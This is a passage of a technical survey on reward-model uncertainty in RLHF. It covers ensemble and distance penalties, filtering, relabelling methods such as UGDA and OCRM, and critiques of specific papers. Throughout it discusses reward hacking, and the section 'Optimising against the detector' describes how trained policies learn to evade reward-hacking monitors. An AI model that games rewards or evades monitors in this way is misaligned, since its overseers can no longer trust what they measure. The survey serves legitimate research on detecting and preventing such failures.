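| 10 | 2.39 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | −9.38 |

At β = 0.1, the normal formula gives a reward far below the lowest member's score, and no weighted average of the four scores could be that low. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about a distribution's shape beyond its variance.

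The choice of β can reverse the ranking of two responses. A response with μ = 3 and σ² = 4.5 has a pessimistic reward of 0.75 at β = 1 and −19.5 at β = 0.1. A familiar but mediocre response with μ = 0 and σ² = 0.5 has rewards of −0.25 and −2.5, so it ranks below the first response at β = 1 but above it at β = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty for simplicity, while noting that the two need not be equal. KL coefficients are often small, and a coefficient of 0.05 would mean subtracting ten times the variance.

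Because the variance is multiplied by such a large number, errors in it matter a great deal. The variance among five ensemble members has a typical relative error of about 71%. For the response with μ = 3, that is an error of about 1.6 points of reward at β = 1 and 16 points at β = 0.1. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, which would change the response's penalized reward at β = 1 from 0.75 to 6 − 9 = −3, so a developer who rescales the rewards must also rescale β.

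Uncertainty lowers the reward here only because the derivation includes an adversary. A Bayesian derivation without one gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution, which would raise the same response's reward to 5.25 at β = 1. The case for pessimism therefore depends on expecting optimisation to favour overrated responses. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its formula in training.

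The formula also requires a variance in units of reward. Posterior variance has those units, but the Mahalanobis distance that IBL subtracts doesn't, so its weight still needs tuning.

### Filtering and early stopping

Filtering removes a response if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In best-of-n selection, the user then receives the highest-scoring remaining response. In reinforcement learning, filtering also changes how the policy learns from the other responses.

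The reward model scored the three summaries in the first section 1.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 2.2 for C, overrating C. Suppose only C exceeds the threshold and training uses each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average.

| Treatment of C | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.23 | −0.53 | +0.77 |
| Reward lowered to 0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.70 |
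| Excluded | +0.15 | −0.15 | none |

Without correction, training makes A less probable even though it is the best summary. Lowering C's reward makes C less probable and both A and B more probable, even though B is clumsy. Filtering out C leaves a fair comparison between A and B but doesn't directly train the policy to avoid C. Filtering therefore suits cases where an unfamiliar response might well be good. It discards more training data as the policy drifts, because a threshold that excludes 1% of responses at first may later exclude most of the batch.

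Early stopping leaves the rewards unchanged and uses the average uncertainty, or the share of outliers, to decide when to end the run. In Miao and colleagues' test with InfoRM, stopping when outliers became common beat a KL penalty on two sets of prompts. The timing may not need to be exact. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. Stopping at half that divergence keeps 95% of the peak gain, and stopping at twice that divergence keeps 92%.

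But stopping training prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones, and no stopping rule can produce a better policy than the best one reached during the run. Improving on that policy requires a reward model that is accurate on the responses the policy would write next.

### New labels for selected responses

The most direct way to get such a reward model is to label the policy's own responses. Labelling all of them is expensive, so Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to choose. Their method, uncertainty-gradient based data augmentation (UGDA), has five steps:

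1. Train an ensemble of three LoRA reward models, run PPO against their mean score and save the policy's responses.
2. Keep the half of the responses on which the ensemble's variance is highest.
3. Keep the more influential half of those, which leaves 25% of all responses. A response is influential if training on it would change the parameters in a direction that also reduces the loss on a set of validation examples.
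4. Have an expert, usually GPT-4, rate each remaining response from 1 to 5.
5. Refit the reward models to these ratings and train the policy further.

The reward models don't score on a scale of 1 to 5, so the method converts each rating to a percentile of the model's existing scores, such as the 80th percentile for a rating of 4. This corrects the order of the responses better than their overall level. If GPT-4 rated every response 1, their new target would still be the 20th percentile of the old scores, however inflated those were.

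Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The table gives the judge's average scores for policies trained with 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter reward models.

| Method | Helpful, 2B | Harmless, 2B | Helpful, 7B | Harmless, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
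| PPO, random 25% relabelled | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Variance penalty | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Variance penalty, random 25% relabelled | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| UGDA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

UGDA did best throughout, and relabelling a random quarter of the responses helped little and often made results worse. Choosing the right responses therefore seems to matter more than adding labels. But the validation examples used for selection came from the helpful and harmless test sets, which may have favoured UGDA. GPT-4 also rated UGDA's responses above those of ordinary PPO, but the ratings used in the method had come from GPT-4 too.

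UGDA measures uncertainty by ensemble variance, so its second step can discard responses that all ensemble members overrate. That step could select these responses if it used distance from the preference data and they were unusual in the chosen features.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a way to refit the reward model without new labels. It assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's judgement exactly, so the best setting depends on which responses matter.

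Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter answers beyond that, but the reward model can only learn a single weight on length. If most of the compared answers have fewer than 200 words, the best weight for them is positive, but if the policy now writes answers of 200 to 400 words, the best weight for those is negative. Collecting more comparisons of short answers only makes the reward model more certain of the positive weight. The estimate is statistically inconsistent for the current policy, because it approaches the wrong value even with unlimited data. A model flexible enough to learn how preference changes with length would not have this problem, given enough comparisons at every length.

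The remedy is to give more weight to old comparisons that the current policy is likely to produce. If the SFT model π₁ wrote both responses and the current policy is π, a comparison's weight is

w = (π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)) / (π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x))

In the example, the few old comparisons of long answers would then dominate the fit and turn the coefficient on length negative. The method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), retrains the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples. It also replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the latest policy, on the grounds that the new reward model is accurate near that policy.

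OCRM improved on PPO in tests on Reddit summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Across three random seeds, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with PPO, 71.4% after one refit and 73.6% after two. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after two refits. The gains were smaller on chatbot prompts, where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 66.1% to 69.5%. The two refits lengthened training from 549 to 653 minutes.

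It's less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Exact weights vary widely because they multiply probability ratios over every token of two responses, so the researchers flattened them by capping each ratio at 10, then raising it to the power of 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore about 1.002, and a comparison whose ratio is e⁻⁵⁰ still has a weight of 0.95. Weights this close to equal lose the theoretical guarantee and may barely change the reward model.

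A single-seed comparison suggests the same. PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and replacing the reference policy without refitting the reward model raised it to 67.5%. OCRM with one refit reached 68.6%, only 1.1 points more, and a second refit raised it to 71.7%. The ablation didn't include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of retraining. Ordinary PPO improved with weaker KL penalties but did not match OCRM.

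Reweighting also can't supply information that the old comparisons lack.

### Adapting to unlabelled responses

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses the policy's new responses without labelling them. Its method, DIAL, adds a second objective to the usual Bradley-Terry loss on labelled comparisons. This objective minimises the Wasserstein distance between the features of the labelled and unlabelled responses, which is the least average distance that one set of points must move to match the other. A second output head learns to tell the two sets apart, and the language model learns features that prevent this.

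Preferences learned on one kind of response should then carry over to the other. Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound: the error on new responses is at most the error on the old ones plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. The bound doesn't account for the possibility that people's preferences change sharply between the two sets, as in the example with 200-word answers. Matching the features could then carry over the wrong preference.

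Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar shortcut. They tested DIAL on picking the odd one out among foods, training the model on labelled examples from one category and unlabelled examples from another. DIAL raised average accuracy on the unlabelled category from 32% to 56%, where chance is 20%. But if the labelled task is to find a vegetable among fruits and the unlabelled task is to find a fruit among vegetables, DIAL could match the labelled and unlabelled examples and still learn to pick whatever is not a fruit, which is wrong on the unlabelled task.

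They also tested DIAL during PPO, on 227 prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. After each pass through the prompts, they sampled new responses from the policy and adapted the reward model to them. Over three seeds, the policy learned faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is encouraging, but correct refusal is a narrow measure of quality, and they didn't test whether adaptation prevents overoptimisation in long, open-ended answers.

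*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states to the reward model through an attention layer that learns which parts of them to use. The reward model relies on its original features at first and gradually gives the new ones more weight. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the attention layer and the scoring layer, which takes little compute.

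R2M trains on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, so the labels come from the reward model's own scores. In the example with three summaries, R2M would pair C with B and train the reward model to prefer C, reinforcing its mistake. A second loss term increases the differences between scores within a group, which could make the model more confident in such mistakes.

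Adding R2M to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm still raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of chatbot prompts, and by 6.3% on Reddit summaries. The hidden states may help the reward model use what it has already learned, but they contain no new human judgements.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A stronger judge can supply new judgements during training. On a hard subset of RM-Bench, the language model DeepSeek-R1 picked the better response 78.9% of the time, while one of the best reward models managed only 46.6%, worse than chance. But DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which is too slow for every comparison. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* therefore uses the variance from SNGP-PM to decide when to call a judge. The model scores a pair of responses and computes

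u = √(1 + λ · variance)

If u is below a threshold, training uses the reward model's predicted difference in reward. Otherwise, the judge decides which response is better or declares a tie. The rule ignores how close the two scores are, because close scores may reflect only aleatoric uncertainty.

The training algorithm needs only the differences between responses, since a response's advantage is its average lead over the other responses to the same prompt. For the three summaries, the reward model's scores give advantages of −0.35 for A, −0.80 for B and +1.15 for C. Suppose both pairs involving C are uncertain, the judge prefers A and B to C, and each verdict counts as a lead of 2 points. The advantages become +1.15, +0.85 and −2.00. The verdicts could also have confirmed that C was good, which a penalty cannot do.

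On RewardBench and RM-Bench, SNGP-PM was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty. For the same number of judge calls, sending the judge uncertain pairs gave more accurate preferences and better policies than sending it random pairs. Both results are good evidence that the uncertainty identifies some of the model's errors.

The number of judge calls depends on how far the policy drifts. Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs, so routing 10% of them to the judge takes about 3 calls per prompt, while routing 60% takes about 17. Raising the threshold would limit the calls but leave more of the uncertain pairs to the reward model. Developers could instead add the judge's verdicts to the preference data and refit, which would reduce later calls but also train the reward model on the judge's errors.

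These research experiments don't show whether AI companies use uncertainty or distance measures when training their products. The OCRM paper says Llama 3's developers trained in several rounds, sampling responses from the model and labelling pairs with a pretrained reward model. This keeps the training data closer to the current policy but doesn't measure distance.

### Measuring distance after a refit

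Refitting changes what a distance means, because both the reference set and the features can change. In the earlier two-feature example, a response 3 units more formal than the reference response had a posterior standard deviation of 2.12. Suppose people label 100 new pairs that differ by 2 units in formality and are otherwise alike. The formality entry of Σ rises from 2 to 102, and the response's standard deviation falls to 0.30. A threshold of 1 would have flagged the response before the refit but no longer does, which is correct because the reward model has learned about formality.

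Changes to the features can change the distance even when the reward model has learned nothing. If retraining doubles every feature and halves every output weight, all the scores stay the same but Euclidean distances double. Mahalanobis distances stay the same if developers re-estimate the mean and covariance from the new features. If they keep the old estimates, the distance of a typical response in a 128-dimensional space centred on zero rises from 11.3 to 22.6, and almost every response looks like an outlier.

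The methods that refit without new labels have problems of their own:

- OCRM resets the KL divergence to zero whenever it replaces the reference policy. If the policy is a normal distribution that moves 2 standard deviations in the same direction in each of three rounds, each round adds only 2 nats by this measure. The divergence from the SFT model, which wrote the labelled responses, reaches 18 nats.
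- DIAL trains the features to make the distance small, so a small distance afterwards is no evidence that the reward model is accurate.
- R2M's features depend on the policy's hidden states, so the distance of an unchanged response can vary from one update to the next.

After each refit, developers need to recompute the reference statistics and set new thresholds using held-out responses, for instance at the 99th percentile of their distances. They should add new responses to the reference set only after someone has labelled them. To track drift over the whole run, they can keep a frozen copy of the original encoder and use it to measure every policy's distance from the original preference data.

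## When distance from the data does not track reward error

Recomputing the reference statistics after a refit keeps the distance accurate, but the distance is useful only if the reward model makes larger errors farther from its data. Dai and colleagues found some support for this, since their proxy reward models agreed with the gold model less often on unsupported responses. But a reward model can also badly overrate responses close to its data, and distant responses can be good.

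### Good responses far from the data

Suppose the summaries in the reference set mention four of a post's key facts on average, with a standard deviation of one. A summary that mentions eight facts and one that mentions none both have a Mahalanobis distance of 4 on this feature, because each is four standard deviations from the mean. Readers would much prefer the summary with eight. Posterior variance has the same symmetry, because reversing the sign of every feature difference leaves it unchanged.

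RLHF is supposed to produce better responses than the reference policy, so some drift is a sign of success. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems and changed only the reward between runs. When the reward came from the answer key, the average response grew from 837 to 1,049 tokens and accuracy on test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.9%. When the reward came from a judge model that never saw the answer key, the average response grew to 1,056 tokens and accuracy rose to 76.8%. With random rewards, neither length nor accuracy changed much.

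Without the answer-key run, the longer responses might have looked like padding that the judge model had encouraged. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not measure distance from a reference set, but an outlier score sensitive to length could have flagged these responses even though they were an improvement.

Defenders of distance penalties can reply that a penalty only raises the score an unfamiliar response needs to win. At the weight of 0.1 that worked best for IBL, the summary with eight facts loses about 0.3 points more than an ordinary one, so it still wins if the reward model scores it higher by more than that. Yu and colleagues add that developers can collect representative good responses fairly easily but cannot list every way of exploiting a reward model. That is a reason to accept some false alarms. How many to accept depends on how much improvement the penalty blocks, and measuring that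 requires labels on the unfamiliar responses.

### Errors close to the data

Suppose labellers choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time because it looks more thorough, but the extra length is worth nothing to a reader who checks it. In the two-feature example, with 400 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 in length, the reward model learns a weight on length of about 1, so it overrates an answer by about 1 point for each extra unit of length.

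The length entry of Σ is now 1 + 400 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 80, so the posterior standard deviation for that answer is 0.11, one ninth of the error. Collecting 40,000 comparisons from the same labellers would reduce the standard deviation to 0.011 without reducing the error.

The standard deviation remains much smaller than the error even when the policy drifts farther. At a length difference of 10, the error is 10 points and the standard deviation is 1.1. A penalty of k standard deviations would stop the policy from lengthening its answers only if k exceeded 9.

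LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, provide some evidence of errors near the data. They tested a public reward model on Reddit summaries similar to its training data. The model agreed with the labellers 72.3% of the time. The Reddit project's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so label noise may explain most of the model's disagreements with the labellers. But the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 14.5 percentage points on average. Label noise does not explain that gap, because a calibrated model would be less confident where labels are noisy.

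Whether labellers' biases count as reward error depends on what we take the true reward to be. The reward model in the example is right to favour length if the true reward is whatever labellers choose, but wrong if it is what people would choose after checking the answers. Distance-aware methods address errors from missing labels, and no calculation on the existing labels can reveal that they are misleading. Reducing that kind of error requires different labels, for instance from people with time to check each answer.

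### A reward model of the wrong form

Now suppose that labellers are right to prefer length, but only up to a point. In every compared pair, one response has a length of 0 and the other a length of 1, and true reward stops rising once length reaches 1. A linear reward model again learns a weight of about 1 and fits the comparisons well. It gives the response at (3, 0) a score of 3, but the true reward is 1.

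The reward model overrates the response by 2 points, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.34. The error is about six standard deviations, or nearly seven with the earlier figure of 0.30, which assumed evenly split choices. The formula assumes that reward is linear in length, so it includes uncertainty about the weight on length but not about whether the relationship is linear.

Other distance measures would show that this response is far from the data. The compared lengths have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so a length of 3 is five standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a length scale of 1 would have about 97% of its maximum variance there, because it does not assume that a trend continues beyond the data.

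SNGP only approximates that kernel, and the approximation can bring the problem back. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) fitted SNGP to one-dimensional data with a wide gap in the middle. Its uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was indistinguishable from the uncertainty where there were data. SNGP's random Fourier features make it a linear model with a finite number of weights, so enough data anywhere can determine all of them.

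The paper's own method, DUE, instead uses inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs that summarise the training data. It keeps the exact kernel, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high at both sizes. Developers who use SNGP for a reward model should therefore check that its variance on unfamiliar responses does not vanish as they add comparisons of familiar ones.

Theory offers limited help with this problem. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that existing analyses of policy-induced shift assume fixed features, which leaves out how a network learns its features and any nonlinear link from features to reward. The paper evaluates a fitted network by the true reward of the policy optimised against it. Developers care about this quantity, but they can't measure it without access to the true reward.

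### Feature collapse

Distance in feature space also fails to track reward error if the network gives very different inputs the same features. Suppose an accurate answer and a fluent but false one have identical features. Their feature difference Δφ is then zero, so the predicted reward difference and its posterior variance are both zero, and the method treats the two answers as equal in quality with no uncertainty.

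Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed how training can cause this in deep kernel learning, which jointly trains a neural network and a Gaussian process on the network's features. The training objective combines a data-fit term with a complexity penalty, measured by the log determinant of the kernel matrix plus noise. Once the fit is about as good as it can get, training can still improve the objective by shrinking the determinant.

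For two inputs with a kernel correlation of ρ and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − ρ². It equals 1.02 when the features are far apart (ρ = 0) but only 0.04 when they are nearly identical (ρ = 0.99). Moving features closer together therefore improves the training objective, and can place unfamiliar inputs among familiar ones.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two kinds of deep kernel model on CIFAR-10 photographs, one using ordinary networks and the other using networks that roughly preserved distances between inputs. They then tested whether the models' uncertainty was higher on images of house numbers.

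| Model | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, distance-preserving | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, distance-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

AUROC is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random photograph, so unconstrained SV-DKL did no better than chance. This failure was barely visible in its accuracy on photographs. The comparison overstates the effect of the constraint alone, because the unconstrained models also used a different network architecture.

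An ordinary reward model's loss contains no determinant, so it does not create this incentive. But any network can discard information that does not help it predict its labels, as Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. If labellers rarely checked facts, whether an answer is true does little to help a reward model predict their labels, so the model may not represent it.

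Distance-preserving constraints are the usual remedy, but their strength is hard to choose. Postels and colleagues trained four methods on handwritten digits with constraints of different strengths, then rotated the test digits. A stronger constraint clearly improved the uncertainty estimates of only one method, which requires the network's features to retain enough information to reconstruct the input. The researchers suspect that methods based on preserving distances did worse because straight-line distance between images means little. Distance between strings of words has the same weakness.

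### Optimising against the detector

The failures described so far would occur even if the policy never adapted to the penalty. Once the reward includes an uncertainty estimate, training also favours bad responses to which the estimate assigns low uncertainty.

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses are bad, and the reward model overrates each by 2 points, so they score 2 points above the good ones. A detector catches 99% of the bad responses and removes this advantage. The rest, 0.1% of all responses, keep it. The table shows results for the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, which multiplies the probability of these uncaught responses relative to the good ones by exp(2/β).

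| | Missed bad responses, as a share of all responses | Share of bad responses that the detector catches |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 99% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 5.2% | 64% |
| After training, β = 0.25 | 75% | 3% |

The detector is the same throughout. Its accuracy falls because training changes which bad responses the policy writes.

Direct evidence of this problem comes from learned detectors of reward hacking, which are not distance measures. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that policies learned to evade detectors that penalised them, and that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training.

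It is uncertain how far this carries over to distance measures. The tests by Miao and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-4 preferred policies trained with the IBL penalty. If those policies had learned to write bad responses with ordinary latent codes, the effect was too small to cancel the penalty's benefit. Longer training or a weaker KL penalty might give a different result, and IBL also depends on InfoRM's latent space.

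A penalty that changes with the policy is harder to evade than a fixed one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes new penalties during training and the algorithm removes old ones. In a test on counselling replies, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, the method found 20 penalties over the run. Developers could similarly update a distance measure with new labels and a new reference set. They can also keep a second measure out of the reward and use it only for monitoring, so that training does not directly push the policy to lower it.

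### When distance falls and ensemble disagreement rises

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative training moved a policy's responses closer to the reward model's data but increased the ensemble's uncertainty about them. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, using DPO with three values of β. A higher β keeps the policy closer to its reference policy.

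They then trained each version further on GSM8K mathematics questions. The reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each fitted to a different resample of UltraFeedback. They measured true performance as accuracy against the answer key. To measure damage, they divided the reward score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run.

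| β | Average standard deviation between reward models | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The cosine distance between the responses' features and the average features of UltraFeedback fell from about 0.175 at the lowest β to 0.163 at the highest. The paper gives rank correlations with β of exactly +1 for damage and uncertainty and −1 for distance.

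Each of these perfect correlations rests on only three settings. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so any particular order has a one-in-six chance of occurring at random. The paper also claims statistical significance at the 5% level for damage, but an exact test on three points cannot reach that level.

The damage measure also has problems. The difference between the ratios was negative for most of training, so the score had grown less than accuracy relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as the reward model overestimating performance, but it indicates the opposite. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because dividing by a starting score close to zero magnified small changes.

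The paper's explanation is that conservative training makes the policy's output less varied, which pushes its responses outside the reward model's data and makes the ensemble uncertain. The measurements do not fit this well. The policies' entropy, which measures how varied their word choices are, was nearly identical at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82). The paper also argues mathematically that higher β lowers entropy, but its derivation implies that higher β raises it. Contrary to its conclusion that the responses moved away from the data, they moved towards it by the paper's own distance measure.

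The design also makes the cause hard to identify. β set the strength of a penalty in both stages, so the results cannot separate their effects. Sahoo and colleagues measured distance before the second stage but averaged the ensemble's uncertainty during it, so the two measurements come from different responses. Cosine distance from an average is also a weak measure of familiarity, because a response can lie near the average of a varied dataset without resembling anything in it.

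Distance and ensemble disagreement may well diverge, and if they do, each could catch errors that the other misses. But this experiment is too small, and its results too inconsistent, to show that conservative training backfires. Sahoo and colleagues themselves call for testing more values of β, other model families and other tasks.

### Tests on shifted inputs

Postels and colleagues tested whether distance-based uncertainty identifies a model's errors as its inputs gradually change. They trained image models, then corrupted the test images with effects such as noise and blur at five levels of severity. They also simulated driving scenes in which the sun set and the rain grew heavier. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. In the street and driving scenes, each prediction labels a single pixel.

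| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU fits normal distributions to the features of a distance-preserving network, so it is the closest of these methods to Mahalanobis distance. It did worst on all four tests, and worse than chance on simulated driving. Yet methods of this kind were competitive at recognising images unlike the training data. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain a lot of information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct, so an image can look unusual without being hard to classify. They say SNGP consistently beat an ordinary network's entropy, but it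 did slightly worse on simulated driving.

These results are a serious warning about using outlier scores to find reward errors, though they do not transfer directly. The test counts every wrong prediction, including those on ambiguous images close to the training data, which a distance measure is not designed to flag. It also includes no optimiser, so although ensembles did well on blurred photographs, nothing searched for images on which all their members were wrong.

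LeVine and colleagues ran a similar test on a reward model. They translated Reddit posts, their summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked whether the model still preferred the summary that labellers had chosen. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
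| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts, which supports measuring distance on responses. LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. Accuracy fell as they changed more words. Confidence initially fell more slowly than accuracy, so the model became overconfident. With heavier changes, the drop in confidence caught up with the drop in accuracy, and calibration became better than on the original summaries.

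The reward model's confidence was therefore most misleading on moderately unfamiliar summaries, the kind of response a drifting policy reaches first. However, the evidence comes from one reward model and one dataset, and random edits produce nonsense that an optimised policy might never write. It is also unclear whether people would still prefer the same summary in heavily edited pairs.

They also tried to detect the shift from the reward model's scores alone, using the energy score −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) for a pair with scores r₁ and r₂. This needs no training data, which developers often do not release. A translated summary pair had a 73% chance of a higher energy score than an English one. But the energy score falls when rewards rise, so an optimised policy's high-scoring responses would look more like the training data. The energy score also depends on the arbitrary constant in each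 prompt's scores. A pair with scores of 1 and 2 has an energy of −2.3, and adding 3 to both scores lowers it to −5.3 without changing any predicted preference.

### Tests on the policy's own responses

Fixed test sets can show whether uncertainty tracks reward error under distribution shifts that researchers choose. Testing this under the shifts that optimisation produces requires true rewards for the policy's own responses. Mathematics problems with known answers provide these rewards without extra labelling.

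*SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for software engineering, explains how poor calibration distorts training when each response is either correct or incorrect. If only half of the responses with a reward of 0.7 are correct, their rewards are 0.2 too high on average, and this error enters the policy update. Algorithms that subtract the average reward for a prompt remove any bias that all its responses share, so the harm comes from bias that differs between responses.

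Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration throughout training. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI, estimates the probability that a final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then left the judge unchanged. They recorded whether each of the policy's 25,600 training responses was correct but did not use this in the reward. They did the same in a run with an ordinary language model judge built on the same base model.

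| | Their judge | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Probability of scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy, over the run | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

Neither judge's average reward rose above the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of overoptimisation. The policy trained on the better-calibrated judge reached 76.8% accuracy and the one trained on the ordinary judge reached 75.5%. With only one run of each, this difference is too small to tell which judge is better.

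The judge became miscalibrated when the problems became harder. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the initial policy mostly failed. Their judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It kept most of its ability to compare answers, ranking correct ones above wrong ones 89% of the time. A distance measure built from features of the responses might not detect this miscalibration, because the main change was in the proportion of correct answers.

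A few new labels can partly fix the problem. On computer programs, which also differed from the mathematics answers used for calibration, 100 labelled examples reduced the judge's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose the same fix for hard mathematics problems but have not tested it there.

This is a better test of reliability under drift than any fixed dataset, because the policy generated the responses and an answer key determined which were correct. But it covers only one small policy, trained for 100 steps against a much larger judge, and it tests the judge's probabilities rather than a separate distance measure. The method also doesn't extend to essays or advice, which have no answer key.

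*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) makes such checks part of training. Its reward model uses records of earlier proposals to predict how well a proposal will work. The algorithm periodically carries out some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and adds the real outcomes to the records. Choosing highly rated proposals matters because optimisation favours them and the original records may not cover them.

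For open-ended writing, this test would need human judgments. Developers could sample pairs of responses to the same prompt at several points in training, have people choose the better response in each pair, and check whether the reward model agrees with them less often when the responses are far from the preference data. The near and far pairs should come from the same point in training, because distance and error both tend to grow over a run whether or not one explains the other. If the reward model agreed with people on 70% of near pairs and 60% of far ones, about 350 pairs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

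A study like this would complement *RewardUQ*, which leaves out policy training to keep its comparison of methods clean. Labellers would also need time to check the responses they compare. If hurried, they might share the preference for length in the earlier example, and the reward model would then appear accurate on the responses it overrates.
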